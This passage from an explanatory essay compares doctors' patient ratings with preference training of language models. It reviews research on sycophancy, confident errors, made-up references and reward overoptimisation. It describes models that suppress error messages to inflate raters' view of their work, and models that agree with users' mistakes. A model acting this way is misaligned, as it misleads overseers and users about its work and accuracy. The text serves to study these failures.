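Adjusting for health could also hide a benefit. If a doctor who explains things well improves a patient's health during the year, comparing patients in equal health removes part of that improvement from the results.

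The 2019 study found the association only in women. The researchers had not predicted this, and it emerged from a series of tests on age, race, education, income and other characteristics. They call their explanations for it speculative.

### Reviews of other research

Most studies of the subject don't use this survey, and few find that satisfied patients fare worse. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) summarised 55 studies from hospitals and primary care. It counted 429 cases in which a better experience went with safer or more effective care, 127 with no association, and few with a negative association.

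A count of this kind doesn't measure the size of each association, and the reviewers acknowledge that journals may favour positive results. Some of the outcomes were also patients' own accounts of their health, and a patient who rated their care generously would overstate their health too. But the balance was similar for health outcomes that someone other than the patient had measured, with 29 positive associations and 11 findings of no association.

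The evidence was strongest for adherence, meaning whether patients follow their doctor's recommended treatment. One analysis covered by the review found that good communication went with better adherence in 125 of 127 studies. A doctor's manner could plausibly improve health this way, because a patient who understands and trusts a doctor is more likely to take the prescribed tablets. But this helps only if the tablets are the right ones. Someone who trusted the 780 mEq bicarbonate answer would be more likely to give the wrong dose.

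RAND's *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* reached a similar conclusion to Doyle's, finding no inherent trade-off between good ratings and good clinical care. In a review of 220 hospital studies, *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, Addo, Mykletun and Olsen (2026) also found mostly positive relationships. But they counted patient satisfaction as an outcome, and patients who report good experiences can be expected to say they are satisfied.

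The newest review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, August 2026), is less encouraging. It examined 30 studies, nearly all of them in hospitals. Seven found that better patient experience was consistently associated with greater safety, six found no association, and 17 had mixed results that depended on the measure or method. None found that worse experience was associated with greater safety. King and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, the lowest of four grades.

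The reviewers nevertheless conclude that improvements in experience and safety can reinforce each other. The studies they reviewed can't establish that, because none was a randomised trial that improved one and measured any change in the other. All the reviewers work for Picker Institute Europe, a charity that provides patient surveys to health services. The lack of contrary results doesn't count against Fenton either, because the review dealt with safety in hospitals and included neither of the two American mortality studies, which followed the general population.

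Some of the positive results also arise because patients rate their care after experiencing the outcome. In one Canadian study that King and colleagues included, patients who had suffered at least one adverse event in hospital gave lower ratings to their doctors, nurses and overall care. Patients usually know if they have fallen or caught an infection, and they rate the hospital lower afterwards. By contrast, people usually rate a chatbot's answer within minutes, before anyone has acted on it.

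### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the surveys measure. Researchers often distinguish experience from satisfaction. *Let Us Take It into Our Own Hands*, an article on patients during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes experience as what happened from the patient's point of view, while satisfaction tends to reflect what the patient expected. For example, a patient may be satisfied with an hour's wait after expecting two, or dissatisfied with good advice to go without antibiotics after expecting to get them.

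Fenton's group and Xu's group disagree about mortality, but both use the same five questions. Fenton's group calls the score satisfaction and Xu's group calls it care experience, so the labels don't settle the dispute. In four of the questions, patients report how often something happened, which has the form of a report of experience, but they still have to judge whether a doctor listened "carefully" or spent "enough" time.

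More factual questions gave the opposite result. Three of the mortality study's four researchers analysed the same survey again in *Primary Care Attributes and Mortality* (Jerant, Fenton and Franks, 2012), published the same year. They used five yes-or-no questions about whether a patient's usual place of care treated new health problems, offered preventive care, referred patients to specialists, was open at night or on weekends, and generally listened to patients and consulted them when choosing between treatments. Patients who answered yes to every question had a death rate 21 per cent lower than those who answered yes to none or had no usual place of care.

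This result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people with no usual place of care, although the estimate barely changed. It could also be confounded if health-conscious people are more likely to find a good practice. Still, the same team, using the same survey and similar adjustments, found associations in opposite directions depending on which questions they chose.

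The period a question covers may also matter. On Fenton's scale, patients gave one overall assessment of all the clinicians they had seen in a year. Fierce Healthcare's *3 keys to evaluating patient experience* reports that researchers advise asking about a particular visit or event, because those ratings correspond more consistently with deaths and readmissions.

Studies also disagree because some compare individual patients and others compare whole hospitals. Suppose that hospital A is better staffed than hospital B, and that both treat a similar mix of patients. Seriously ill patients rate A 9 out of 10 and the rest rate it 8, while the ratings for B are 7 and 6. At A, 4 per cent of the seriously ill and 1 per cent of the rest die, compared with 6 and 2 per cent at B. Within each hospital, the patients who give higher ratings die more often, but A, the hospital with the higher ratings,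 has the lower death rate.

Hospitals with higher patient ratings tend to have better clinical outcomes. *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?*, from the Center for Health Journalism, describes a Harvard study in which American hospitals with higher ratings had fewer deaths and readmissions. A study of 10,274 online ratings of English hospitals found the same. Comparing hospitals reduces the problem of individual illness, but hospitals also differ in other ways that could explain the link. A well-funded hospital may have both better surgeons and more pleasant wards, and its patients could be rating the wards.

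The choice of outcome also matters. Patients can report whether a doctor explained a prescription, and they usually notice a fall or an infection, but they are much less likely to know whether the prescription was the best one available. Death is an objective outcome, but it depends on so much besides medical care that it is weak evidence of whether a particular decision was right. Hays cites a 2007 study that found no significant association even between better technical care and patients' later physical health.

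### Ratings and technical quality

Technical quality is the extent to which care follows medical evidence, for example whether a patient with diabetes has regular eye examinations. It is more useful than survival for testing whether raters can judge accuracy, because it concerns what the doctor decided. Patients' ratings usually have little connection with technical quality. Fenton and colleagues cite a 2006 study of vulnerable older patients that found no association between the two, and two larger comparisons that found little or no correlation between satisfaction and standard quality measures. Doyle and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Some hospital studies found that better-rated hospitals gave better care for heart attacks and pneumonia, while two studies that checked patients' medical records found no association.

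Online ratings follow the same pattern. *A cross-sectional study assessing the association between online ratings* (Emmert, Adelhardt and colleagues, 2015) compared ratings of 65 German medical practices on two websites with 21 facts about each practice, including how well it managed diabetes, asthma and heart disease. On both sites, practices with better online ratings also did better in a separate patient survey. A few clinical measures were associated with better ratings on one site or the other, but none on both. With so many comparisons and so few practices, some of these links were probably due to chance.

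Emmert and colleagues also describe a larger English study of 16,952 online ratings of family practices. The ratings correlated at between 0.36 and 0.48 with a national patient survey, but at less than 0.18 with measures of clinical care. Patients agreed with one another about what a practice was like to visit, but their opinions contained very little information about how well it treated disease.

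Sanghavi and colleagues ran the most careful test, which looked at unnecessary care. They selected eight services that usually don't help the patient, such as a scan in the first six weeks of ordinary back pain or a prostate cancer test for a man over 75. For each of 100,743 primary care clinicians, they used Medicare claims to estimate how much of this care the clinician's patients received. The clinicians' ratings came from a much smaller sample of almost entirely different patients, so a patient's own illness or enthusiasm for medicine could not produce a link between ratings and unnecessary care.

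Clinicians whose patients received more unnecessary care did not get better ratings. The only notable difference was that their patients more often reported long waits. This weakens the explanation Fenton's group offered for the extra deaths, that doctors earn satisfaction by overtreating people. It doesn't rule it out, since the study covered only eight services in an older population, and averaging over a clinician's patients could hide what happens when a doctor refuses one patient's request. The result also weakens the case for using ratings to identify good doctors, since patients did not rate clinicians lower for unnecessary care, except on waiting times.

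The possibility that higher ratings go with worse outcomes has the least support of the three. It depends on a single American survey, and in the larger sample the association appears only after adjustment for patients' self-reported health. The evidence better supports a weak positive relationship between ratings and outcomes overall, mainly in comparisons between hospitals and for harms that patients can notice. For technical quality, the evidence best supports almost no relationship with ratings. Whether a chatbot has recommended the right dose is a question of technical quality, so the medical evidence gives little reason to expect lay raters either to prefer wrong answers as such or to reliably favour right ones.

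## What doctors do when patient ratings count

The weak link between ratings and good care was observed among doctors and hospitals doing their ordinary work. It doesn't show what happens when a doctor tries to raise a rating, perhaps because pay or future bookings depend on it. That case is the closer parallel to preference training. The doctor might explain more and listen better, but might also give patients whatever they like most, whether or not they need it.

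Research on antibiotics offers good evidence that patients reward some unneeded treatment. There is much less evidence that doctors prescribe to get good ratings, and very little that pursuing ratings has harmed patients.

### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

Viruses cause most colds and coughs, and antibiotics do nothing against viruses. When a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a cold, researchers can therefore be fairly sure that the decision was wrong, whatever the patient thought of it. Telemedicine companies have records of both what the doctor prescribed and how the patient rated the doctor after the video visit.

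In a 2018 study, Kathryn Martinez of the Cleveland Clinic and her co-authors analysed 8,437 such visits for respiratory infections. According to WHYY's *Patients give doctors high marks for prescribing antibiotics for common sniffles*, an antibiotic prescription was more strongly associated with satisfaction than anything else they examined. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a similar study in which parents rated their children's visits. The largest of the three studies, *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024), covers 47,695 rated visits by adults. The table gives the share of visits rated five stars and compares the odds of five stars with an antibiotic to the odds with no prescription.

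| Patients | No prescription | Another drug | Antibiotic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2018 | 72% | 86% | 90% | 3.5 |
| Children, 2019 | 80.8% | 88.9% | 93.4% | 3.38 |
| Adults, 2024 | 92.4% | 95.6% | 97.7% | 2.56 |

The 2018 odds ratio comes directly from the percentages, while the other two also adjust for differences between visits. Odds ratios like these make the effect seem larger than it is. In the 2024 study, patients without a prescription gave about 12 five-star ratings for every lower one. Multiplying those odds by 2.56 gives about 31 to one, but this raises the five-star share only from 92.4 to 96.9 per cent.

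Kambam and colleagues doubt that such a difference is meaningful. Martinez thinks small differences matter on these platforms, because patients choosing a doctor often distinguish between 4.7 and 4.9 stars. In the 2024 counts, visits without a prescription averaged 4.83 stars, visits with an antibiotic 4.97, and visits with some other drug, often a cough medicine or nasal spray, 4.93. If the prescriptions caused these differences, a doctor could get roughly three-quarters of the gain by prescribing another drug instead of an antibiotic.

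The prescriptions may not have caused the higher ratings, since nobody assigned them at random and sicker patients may be more likely to get a drug and more grateful for attention. But relief from the drug can't explain the 2024 ratings, because patients gave them immediately after the visit. The prescriptions weren't medically sound either, because the study covered only upper respiratory infections and bronchitis, for which antibiotics are never indicated, and left out anyone with a second diagnosis that might have justified one. Patients also gave higher ratings after a diagnosis of bronchitis than after one of upper respiratory infection. The researchers suggest that the more serious-sounding name made patients feel the doctor had taken their symptoms seriously.

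It is less clear whether doctors who prescribe more get better overall ratings. Healthcare Dive reports that in Martinez's study, doctors who prescribed antibiotics at least half the time reached the top quarter for satisfaction. In the children's study, paediatricians' odds of prescribing an antibiotic were less than half those of other doctors, yet parents rated them higher.

### Guessing what patients want

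Patients who see a doctor in person may care less about the prescription. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* (Coenen, Francis and colleagues, 2013) reports on 2,690 adults who consulted a doctor or nurse about a cough in 13 European countries. Just over half got antibiotics. About 95 per cent of those who rated their consultation were satisfied, and the researchers found no general difference in satisfaction between people with and without a prescription.

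Only patients who had hoped for an antibiotic were less satisfied when they didn't get one (odds ratio 0.39). If 95 per cent of other patients were satisfied, that ratio would mean about 88 per cent of these patients were. The study could have missed a moderate effect on patients in general, because only 123 patients were not satisfied. Patients reported their hopes after the consultation, when they already knew whether they had got an antibiotic.

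This finding may help explain the telemedicine results. If many people book a video visit because they want an antibiotic, the average rating will depend on whether they get one, even though other patients don't mind.

The cough study also found that the odds of clinicians prescribing antibiotics were 12 times higher when they thought the patient wanted them, after adjustment for symptoms and the patient's own wishes. When the patient actually hoped for antibiotics, the odds were only about 2.5 times higher. Clinicians often misjudged their patients, recognising about half of those who hoped for antibiotics and only 15 of the 123 who left unsatisfied.

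Some clinicians may have justified a prescription afterwards by saying the patient wanted it, which would exaggerate how much their beliefs about patients' wishes affected prescribing. Even if the result is accurate, it shows doctors responding to what they think patients want, and gives no evidence that they were trying to raise their ratings. Patients recorded those ratings in a research diary, not in a public review.

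Patients recovered at about the same speed with or without antibiotics, so those who took them risked side effects, such as severe diarrhoea, for no visible benefit. Overuse also breeds resistant bacteria, which mostly harms other people. Coenen and colleagues measured neither harm, and their study can't show how many fewer prescriptions doctors would write if they stopped worrying about satisfaction.

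### When payment depends on the answers

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, bases part of its hospital payments on a patient survey called HCAHPS. Three questions about pain used to count towards those payments. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* reproduces them: whether patients had needed medicine for pain, how often staff had controlled it well, and how often staff had done "everything they could" to help.

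Doctors complained that these questions encouraged them to prescribe opioids. In *SHM submits comments to CMS on OPPS proposed rule*, the Society of Hospital Medicine warned that many hospitals linked the scores to doctors' own bonuses, individually or in groups, although the survey wasn't designed for that. In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic*, several clinicians said that the payment policy had contributed to inappropriate opioid use. One hospital doctor recalled colleagues doing whatever they could to avoid a "not satisfied" on the pain question. These are first-hand accounts of pressure, but they don't compare the prescriptions of doctors whose pay depended on the scores with those of doctors whose pay didn't.

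In November 2016 the agency that runs Medicare removed the pain questions from the payment formula. It said it wanted to eliminate any financial pressure to overprescribe, though it also said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect".

Evidence from Michigan somewhat supports the agency's doubts. AJMC's *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery* describes a study that found no association between hospitals' pain scores and their opioid prescribing after surgery. However, hospital-wide scores could hide the effect of individual doctors' refusals to prescribe, and the survey asked about pain during the stay, which later prescriptions can't affect. Even if opioids don't raise scores, doctors who believe they do may prescribe more of them.

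A surgical department that reduced its opioid prescribing saw almost no drop in its ratings either. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient Satisfaction Scores* reports that surgeons cut the opioids they gave patients to take home by 56.5 per cent, from the equivalent of about 33 oxycodone tablets to about 15. Patients' average rating of their pain control went from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5. But only 25 patients answered after the change, too few to detect a small decline.

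A fall in hospital opioid prescribing after the payment rule changed would not be enough to blame the old questions, because Healthcare Dive puts the peak in opioid prescribing at 2010, years earlier. The reform, as first proposed, also left hospitals with a reputation to protect, since Medicare planned to keep collecting and publishing the answers, according to the American Hospital Association's *HHS proposes hospital VBP change, other actions combat opioid epidemic* (2016).

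It is also unclear how much hospitals responded to the payments. A study in *Health Affairs*, as summarised by the American Hospital Association, tracked patient experience from 2008 to 2014 and found that scores improved more slowly after Medicare tied payment to them than before. This is evidence against the simple view that hospitals gave unneeded treatment to get high scores, though an incentive may distort care even if it fails to raise ratings.

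### Refusing a request without losing the patient

Doctors who refuse requests tend to get lower ratings. *When Physicians Say No* (Magnan, Franks and colleagues, 2020) cites several earlier studies with this result and looks for what reduces the drop in ratings. The study surveyed 1,141 patients at a family clinic in California. In 867 visits, patients had asked for something, such as a scan, a drug or a referral. In 182 of these, they said the doctor had refused, ignored or only partly met a request.

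After such a refusal, patients who had seen their usual doctor ranked 12.4 percentile points higher in satisfaction than those who had seen someone else. This may be because patients trust their usual doctor more or expect to be able to ask again. Usual doctors also refused less often, so perhaps they turned down only the clearest cases. Magnan and colleagues didn't record what the doctors said or whether the requests were reasonable.

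*Antibiotics for acute respiratory tract infections* (Courtenay, Rowbotham and colleagues, 2017) provides more direct evidence about communication, from a survey of 120 British patients with respiratory infections who had seen a nurse or pharmacist qualified to prescribe. Only a third received antibiotics, while 87 per cent received information, reassurance or a physical examination. Satisfaction was high, and patients credited it to clear explanations and to a prescriber who took them seriously. One nurse examined people even when there was no medical need, because it reassured them.

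Patients who expected an antibiotic and didn't get one were still less satisfied, so communication didn't remove all of the disappointment. The sample may also make the prescribers look better than they were, because they recruited the patients themselves and could have left out those whose visits had gone badly. Courtenay and colleagues conclude that expectations did not unduly influence prescribing, but 46 per cent of patients who expected an antibiotic got one, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. With so few patients and such a strict test, a gap of that size might not reach statistical significance.

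The 2024 telemedicine study had the most encouraging results. All its clinicians had taken a course on antibiotics that used role play to teach them how to talk to patients. Their antibiotic prescribing rates were almost 75 per cent below published telemedicine rates for upper respiratory infections, and 50 per cent below them for bronchitis. Yet patients gave five stars to 95 per cent of the visits they rated, compared with 87 per cent in Martinez's study. The 2024 study had no control group, and its patients came from a later period and may have had different expectations, so the course may explain only part of these results.

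Longer explanations alone seem to raise ratings only slightly. Each extra minute multiplied the odds of five stars by 1.03, so five more minutes would raise the share of five-star ratings for visits without a prescription from 92.4 to about 93.4 per cent. Patients' knowledge may also matter. In a Turkish survey, *Patient Expectations, Satisfaction and Perceptions of Specialization in Family Medicine*, people who disagreed that they would be pleased if their doctor agreed to prescribe antibiotics had higher health literacy.

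A good manner can therefore help patients accept accurate advice. For example, a patient with a cold is more likely to accept that they don't need an antibiotic if the doctor explains why. Training a model to explain itself clearly and warmly could help in the same way, provided its advice is right.

### How far the comparison with preference training goes

Patient ratings are most like ratings of model answers in their timing. The telemedicine patients rated their doctors before any drug could have worked, and a rater comparing two answers about bicarbonate has to decide before anyone has acted on them. Both can judge whether the advice sounds thorough and considerate, but not how the patient will be a week later.

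Models also adapt to ratings, and this is more certain for them than for doctors. Researchers have yet to establish that ratings change what doctors prescribe, whereas preference training is designed to change a model's answers until they score better. It is still unclear which changes the training makes.

Prescribing in the antibiotic studies resembles sycophancy more than persuasive error in general. An unneeded prescription is part of the doctor's advice rather than the way it is delivered, and it earns a better rating mainly because it gives patients what they came for.

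Patients also live with the results of their care and can change their minds, whereas a paid rater usually moves on to the next comparison. This advantage is limited because patients can misjudge what caused those results. In the European study, the typical cough took 12 days to clear with or without antibiotics, but a patient who took antibiotics could easily credit them with the recovery.

Doctors have duties that ratings don't measure. In 85 per cent of the 2024 visits they gave no antibiotic, although prescribing one might have raised their ratings slightly. Professional guidelines, their training and presumably conscience restrained them. Preference training also restrains a model, through a penalty that keeps it near its starting point, but the penalty applies equally whether a change makes an answer truer or makes it false.

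The largest difference between doctors and language models is how strongly ratings influence them. The typical clinician in the 2024 study had 172 visits in the year, of which patients rated about 120. Suppose this clinician prescribed antibiotics in half of the rated visits and nothing in the other half. At the study's rates, the patients given antibiotics would leave one or two ratings below five stars, and the other patients would leave four or five such ratings. Few clinicians would notice that difference, let alone change their practice because of it. Preference training scores every answer, so a model can learn a habit from an advantage too slight for a doctor to notice.

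## When a rating bias produces persuasive error

A model can learn to sound confident without becoming less accurate. If its confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones, a reward for confidence favours correct answers even when raters never check facts. Whether accuracy falls depends on which answers the model tended to give before training and on whether raters can recognise the correct ones.

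The training objective, average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, has an exact solution:

trained probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of starting probability × e^(reward / β) over all possible answers, which makes the trained probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities are the solution because the objective equals β × log Z minus β times the model's distance from them. The first term is fixed and a distance can't be negative, so the objective is highest when the model matches these probabilities exactly.

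### When confident answers are usually right

In an invented example, a model gives four kinds of answer. Raters' choices produce a reward of 2 for confidence and 0.5 for correctness, and β is 1.

| Kind of answer | Before training | Reward | e^reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 30% | 2.5 | 12.18 | 70.4% |
| Correct and hedged | 30% | 0.5 | 1.65 | 9.5% |
| Wrong and confident | 10% | 2 | 7.39 | 14.2% |
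| Wrong and hedged | 30% | 0 | 1 | 5.8% |

Accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, even though the reward for confidence is four times the reward for correctness. Accuracy would still rise to 71 per cent with no reward for correctness, because half of the correct answers were confident to begin with, compared with a quarter of the wrong ones.

But the share of wrong answers that are confident rises from 25 to 71 per cent. If raters accept every confident answer and reject every hedged one, that share is their false positive rate. Confident answers are more reliable than before (83 per cent correct, up from 75), but there are more than twice as many of them, so someone who acts only on confident answers would now act on 14 wrong ones in every hundred questions instead of 10.

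Studies of calibration have found a similar pattern. When a well-calibrated model is 70 per cent confident, it is right 70 per cent of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence from OpenAI that preference training can harm calibration even while accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a possible cause. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favour highly confident answers whether or not they are correct.

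Raters' preference for confident answers may not fully explain overconfidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), which tested a small model on seven benchmarks, attributes overconfidence to reward-based training in general, because such training concentrates probability on fewer answers. In addition, calibration concerns a model's stated or calculated confidence, which may not match its tone.

### When the misconception sounds confident

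Now suppose the question concerns a common misconception. The model has read many confident statements of the false belief, so its wrong answers are more often confident than its correct ones. In the third column of the table, the rewards for confidence and correctness are the same as before. In the last column, raters can't check the answer, so correctness gets no reward.

| Kind of answer | Before training | After, with a reward for correctness | After, with none |
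|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 10% | 28.8% | 20.8% |
| Correct and hedged | 30% | 11.7% | 8.4% |
| Wrong and confident | 30% | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| Wrong and hedged | 30% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| **All correct answers** | **40%** | **40.5%** | **29.2%** |

Accuracy barely changes with the small reward for correctness, but confident errors become much more common. If that reward is removed, accuracy falls to 29 per cent. A correctness reward of about 0.48 would be just enough to keep accuracy at 40 per cent, so raters can care far more about confidence than about truth without making the model less accurate, as long as they notice the truth some of the time.

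Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for when training makes an unwanted kind of answer more common. Applied to wrong answers, it is:

change in the share of wrong answers = share wrong × share correct × (W − C) / Z

Both shares are the values before training. W is the average of e^(reward / β) among the wrong answers, and C is the average among the correct ones. For the last column of the table, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.4 × (4.19 − 2.60) / 3.56, or about 0.11, which is the fall in accuracy from 40 to 29 per cent.

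The rule also implies that biased ratings should do little damage on questions the starting model almost always answers correctly, because training has very few wrong answers to amplify. The exception is when those wrong answers earn an extremely high reward. The risk is greater on questions where the model gives a mix of right and wrong answers.

### Rewards for agreeing with a mistake

Shapira and his co-authors developed this theory to explain sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and, for each question, had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Publicly available reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

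To test whether this gap predicts behaviour, they used best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher and more truthful on the others. The same reward model can therefore reduce one error while increasing another, and an average over all questions could hide both changes. The researchers told the model whether to agree or correct, so the scores may not reflect the answers it would have written unprompted.

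A majority of raters favouring agreement isn't enough to produce such a gap, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of an answer's probability of winning divided by its probability of losing. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1 per cent in the tenth, where it is absurd. The first nine comparisons contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.60, so the average is about −0.1 and the reward slightly favours correction. If the formula fits the raters' choices well, a few errors that almost all raters notice can outweigh many that most raters accept.

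Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters sometimes reward agreement with a false belief because they hold it themselves. They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, but they haven't tested this.

They also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making the model more sycophantic. The same calculation for the misconception example gives a penalty of 0.48 on wrong answers, equal to the correctness reward that kept accuracy steady. But applying the penalty requires knowing which answers are wrong, and the raters in that example had no way to tell.

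### Errors the rater cannot see

Raters can reward a misleading answer even if they have no preference for confident or long answers. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who judge consistently by their own beliefs but see only part of what the model did.

In one of their examples, a model installs software and the rater reads a log of the results. A failed installation normally leaves an error message, but the model can suppress it. The rater then sees a blank entry, which could also mean that the model never tried. Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6 (these values are invented). If the rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the blank entry hides a failure, the entry is worth 0.1 × −6, or −0.6. That is better than −5, so training rewards hiding the error. If the rater puts the chance at 90 per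 cent, the blank entry is worth −5.4, and training rewards leaving the error visible.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The model gets better ratings by making raters overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best possible work. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the model does worse work to stop raters underestimating that work. For example, it might prove that an installation succeeded by filling the log with details the user doesn't want. A chatbot that pads a simple answer with every step of its working could be doing the same.

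They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not actually the best, it must show at least one of these faults. The average rating equals true quality, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. So if one model gets better ratings than another despite doing worse work, raters must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The proof assumes that the same behaviour always looks the same to the rater.

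The theory also applies to the bicarbonate question, even though the rater can read the whole answer. The answer shows the arithmetic but not what would happen to a patient who received 780 mEq in four hours. A rater who believes that careful arithmetic usually leads to the right dose would reasonably prefer that answer.

If raters knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly, their ratings would be right on average. In the misconception example, three-quarters of the confident answers are wrong, and a rater who knew this would have no reason to reward confidence. Lang and colleagues tested an adjusted training method that accounts for the rater's limited view. In four runs on toy problems, the adjusted method found the best behaviour three times and the standard method never did. The adjusted method failed in the fourth run because the ratings didn't contain enough information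 to identify the best behaviour. It also requires knowing what raters believe about what they can't see.

Even perfect ratings can't guarantee that a model is honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that reports what it believes with one that predicts which answer its evaluators will accept. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, the two models can earn identical rewards, so feedback on their answers can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only later, on a question that the evaluators would get wrong. The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't estimate how often the second kind of model would emerge. If the ratings contain mistakes that a model can predict, however, the second kind earns higher rewards.

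The problem remains when a judge model replaces human raters. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that when the judge has no reference answer, training against it can make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

### Manner that is cheap, and manner that is false

Even when raters can't see errors, a model could earn its reward by learning to answer both correctly and confidently. Whether it does depends partly on how often it already gives such answers. If a model starts out giving a confident wrong answer 30 per cent of the time and the correct one 0.1 per cent of the time, the correct answer needs a reward advantage of 5.7 at β = 1 just to become equally likely. Changing the tone of an answer the model already gives requires a much smaller reward advantage.

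Actual training may favour the easy improvement even more than the formula suggests. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a simplified model that improves in small steps. If the model already gives a mediocre answer often, that answer can attract so much probability that progress towards a rarer, better answer stalls for an arbitrarily long time. Some errors in the reward are therefore useful, since scoring the mediocre answer too low can steer the model away from it. Other errors may do almost no harm, for instance when they affect the score of an answer that the model hardly ever gives.

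Length is the best studied of the stylistic features that a model can easily change. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that much of the measured gain from preference training comes from longer answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

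In the worked examples, a model can change its confidence without changing its correctness, and vice versa. Some kinds of manner, such as length, can't be separated from content in this way. A longer answer contains more statements, and each of them could be wrong. If each statement independently has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, an answer with five statements has a 77 per cent chance of being entirely correct, and an answer with twenty has only a 36 per cent chance.

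References are a clearer case. If raters like answers with sources and the model has no real ones to cite, it can include them only by making them up. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that models invent authors and journals because they have been trained to produce what looks like knowledge. This is a philosophical argument rather than an experiment, and models could also invent references by imitating their training text. If the argument is right, rewarding manner directly rewards the false statement, and the error would become more common even if the model's confident answers were otherwise reliable.

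### Optimising too hard

Developers also choose how strongly to optimise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of stronger optimisation. They used a large reward model in place of human raters because human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

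For best-of-n selection, the result fitted a simple curve:

gain in the large model's score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The gain peaks at d = a / (2b) and disappears at d = a / b. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results. The curve for reinforcement learning has a slightly different form, but it also rises and then falls.

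Random noise in the reward can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward equals true quality plus independent noise, higher rewards still mean higher quality on average, as long as quality follows a bell curve and the noise either does too or stays within narrow limits. If quality and noise vary equally, every two extra points of reward bring one extra point of quality on average. So inconsistent raters make training less efficient, but the model keeps improving.

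A more likely cause is that the reward model learns a rule that holds for ordinary answers but fails for extreme ones. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, it may learn that longer is better without limit. The researchers had seen trained models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation strengthens. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Three of these patterns appear in the worked examples as β shrinks. In the first example, accuracy climbs towards 100 per cent. In the misconception example, if correctness adds 0.5 to the reward, accuracy dips very slightly and then climbs, since the correct and confident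 answer has the highest reward. If correctness adds nothing, accuracy falls towards 25 per cent.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of the remaining pattern, in which quality rises and then falls. A model gives two common answers 49 per cent of the time each, with true quality of 0.9 and 0.6, and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. A third answer appears 2 per cent of the time and has a quality of only 0.4 but a reward of 0.64. Under the exponential formula, average quality begins at 0.74 and rises to about 0.86 as the best answer replaces the second. With stronger optimisation, the model gives the rare answer more and more often, and quality falls towards 0.4. A developer who looked only at typical answers before training would have seen rewards that mostly tracked quality.

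More ratings let developers optimise further, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's kind of experiment with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The trend persisted when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the choices. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that rubric rewards can also be optimised too far in medical and scientific training.

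These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the judge it learned from. They treat that judge as correct, so they can't detect an error that the judge accepts, and Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. Collecting new ratings during training can correct a reward model that has drifted from its raters, but not a mistake that the raters share.

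## The direct experiment on misleading raters and its re-run

Testing whether training makes errors more convincing to people requires human evaluators and an independent record of which answers are right. Wen and colleagues had both, and their study, presented in 2025 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the most direct test so far of whether preference training produces persuasive error. Their evaluators accepted far more wrong answers after the model's training than before. Other researchers then found that, for the reading questions, the reward calculation had left out the text needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

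### Two tasks and three rewards

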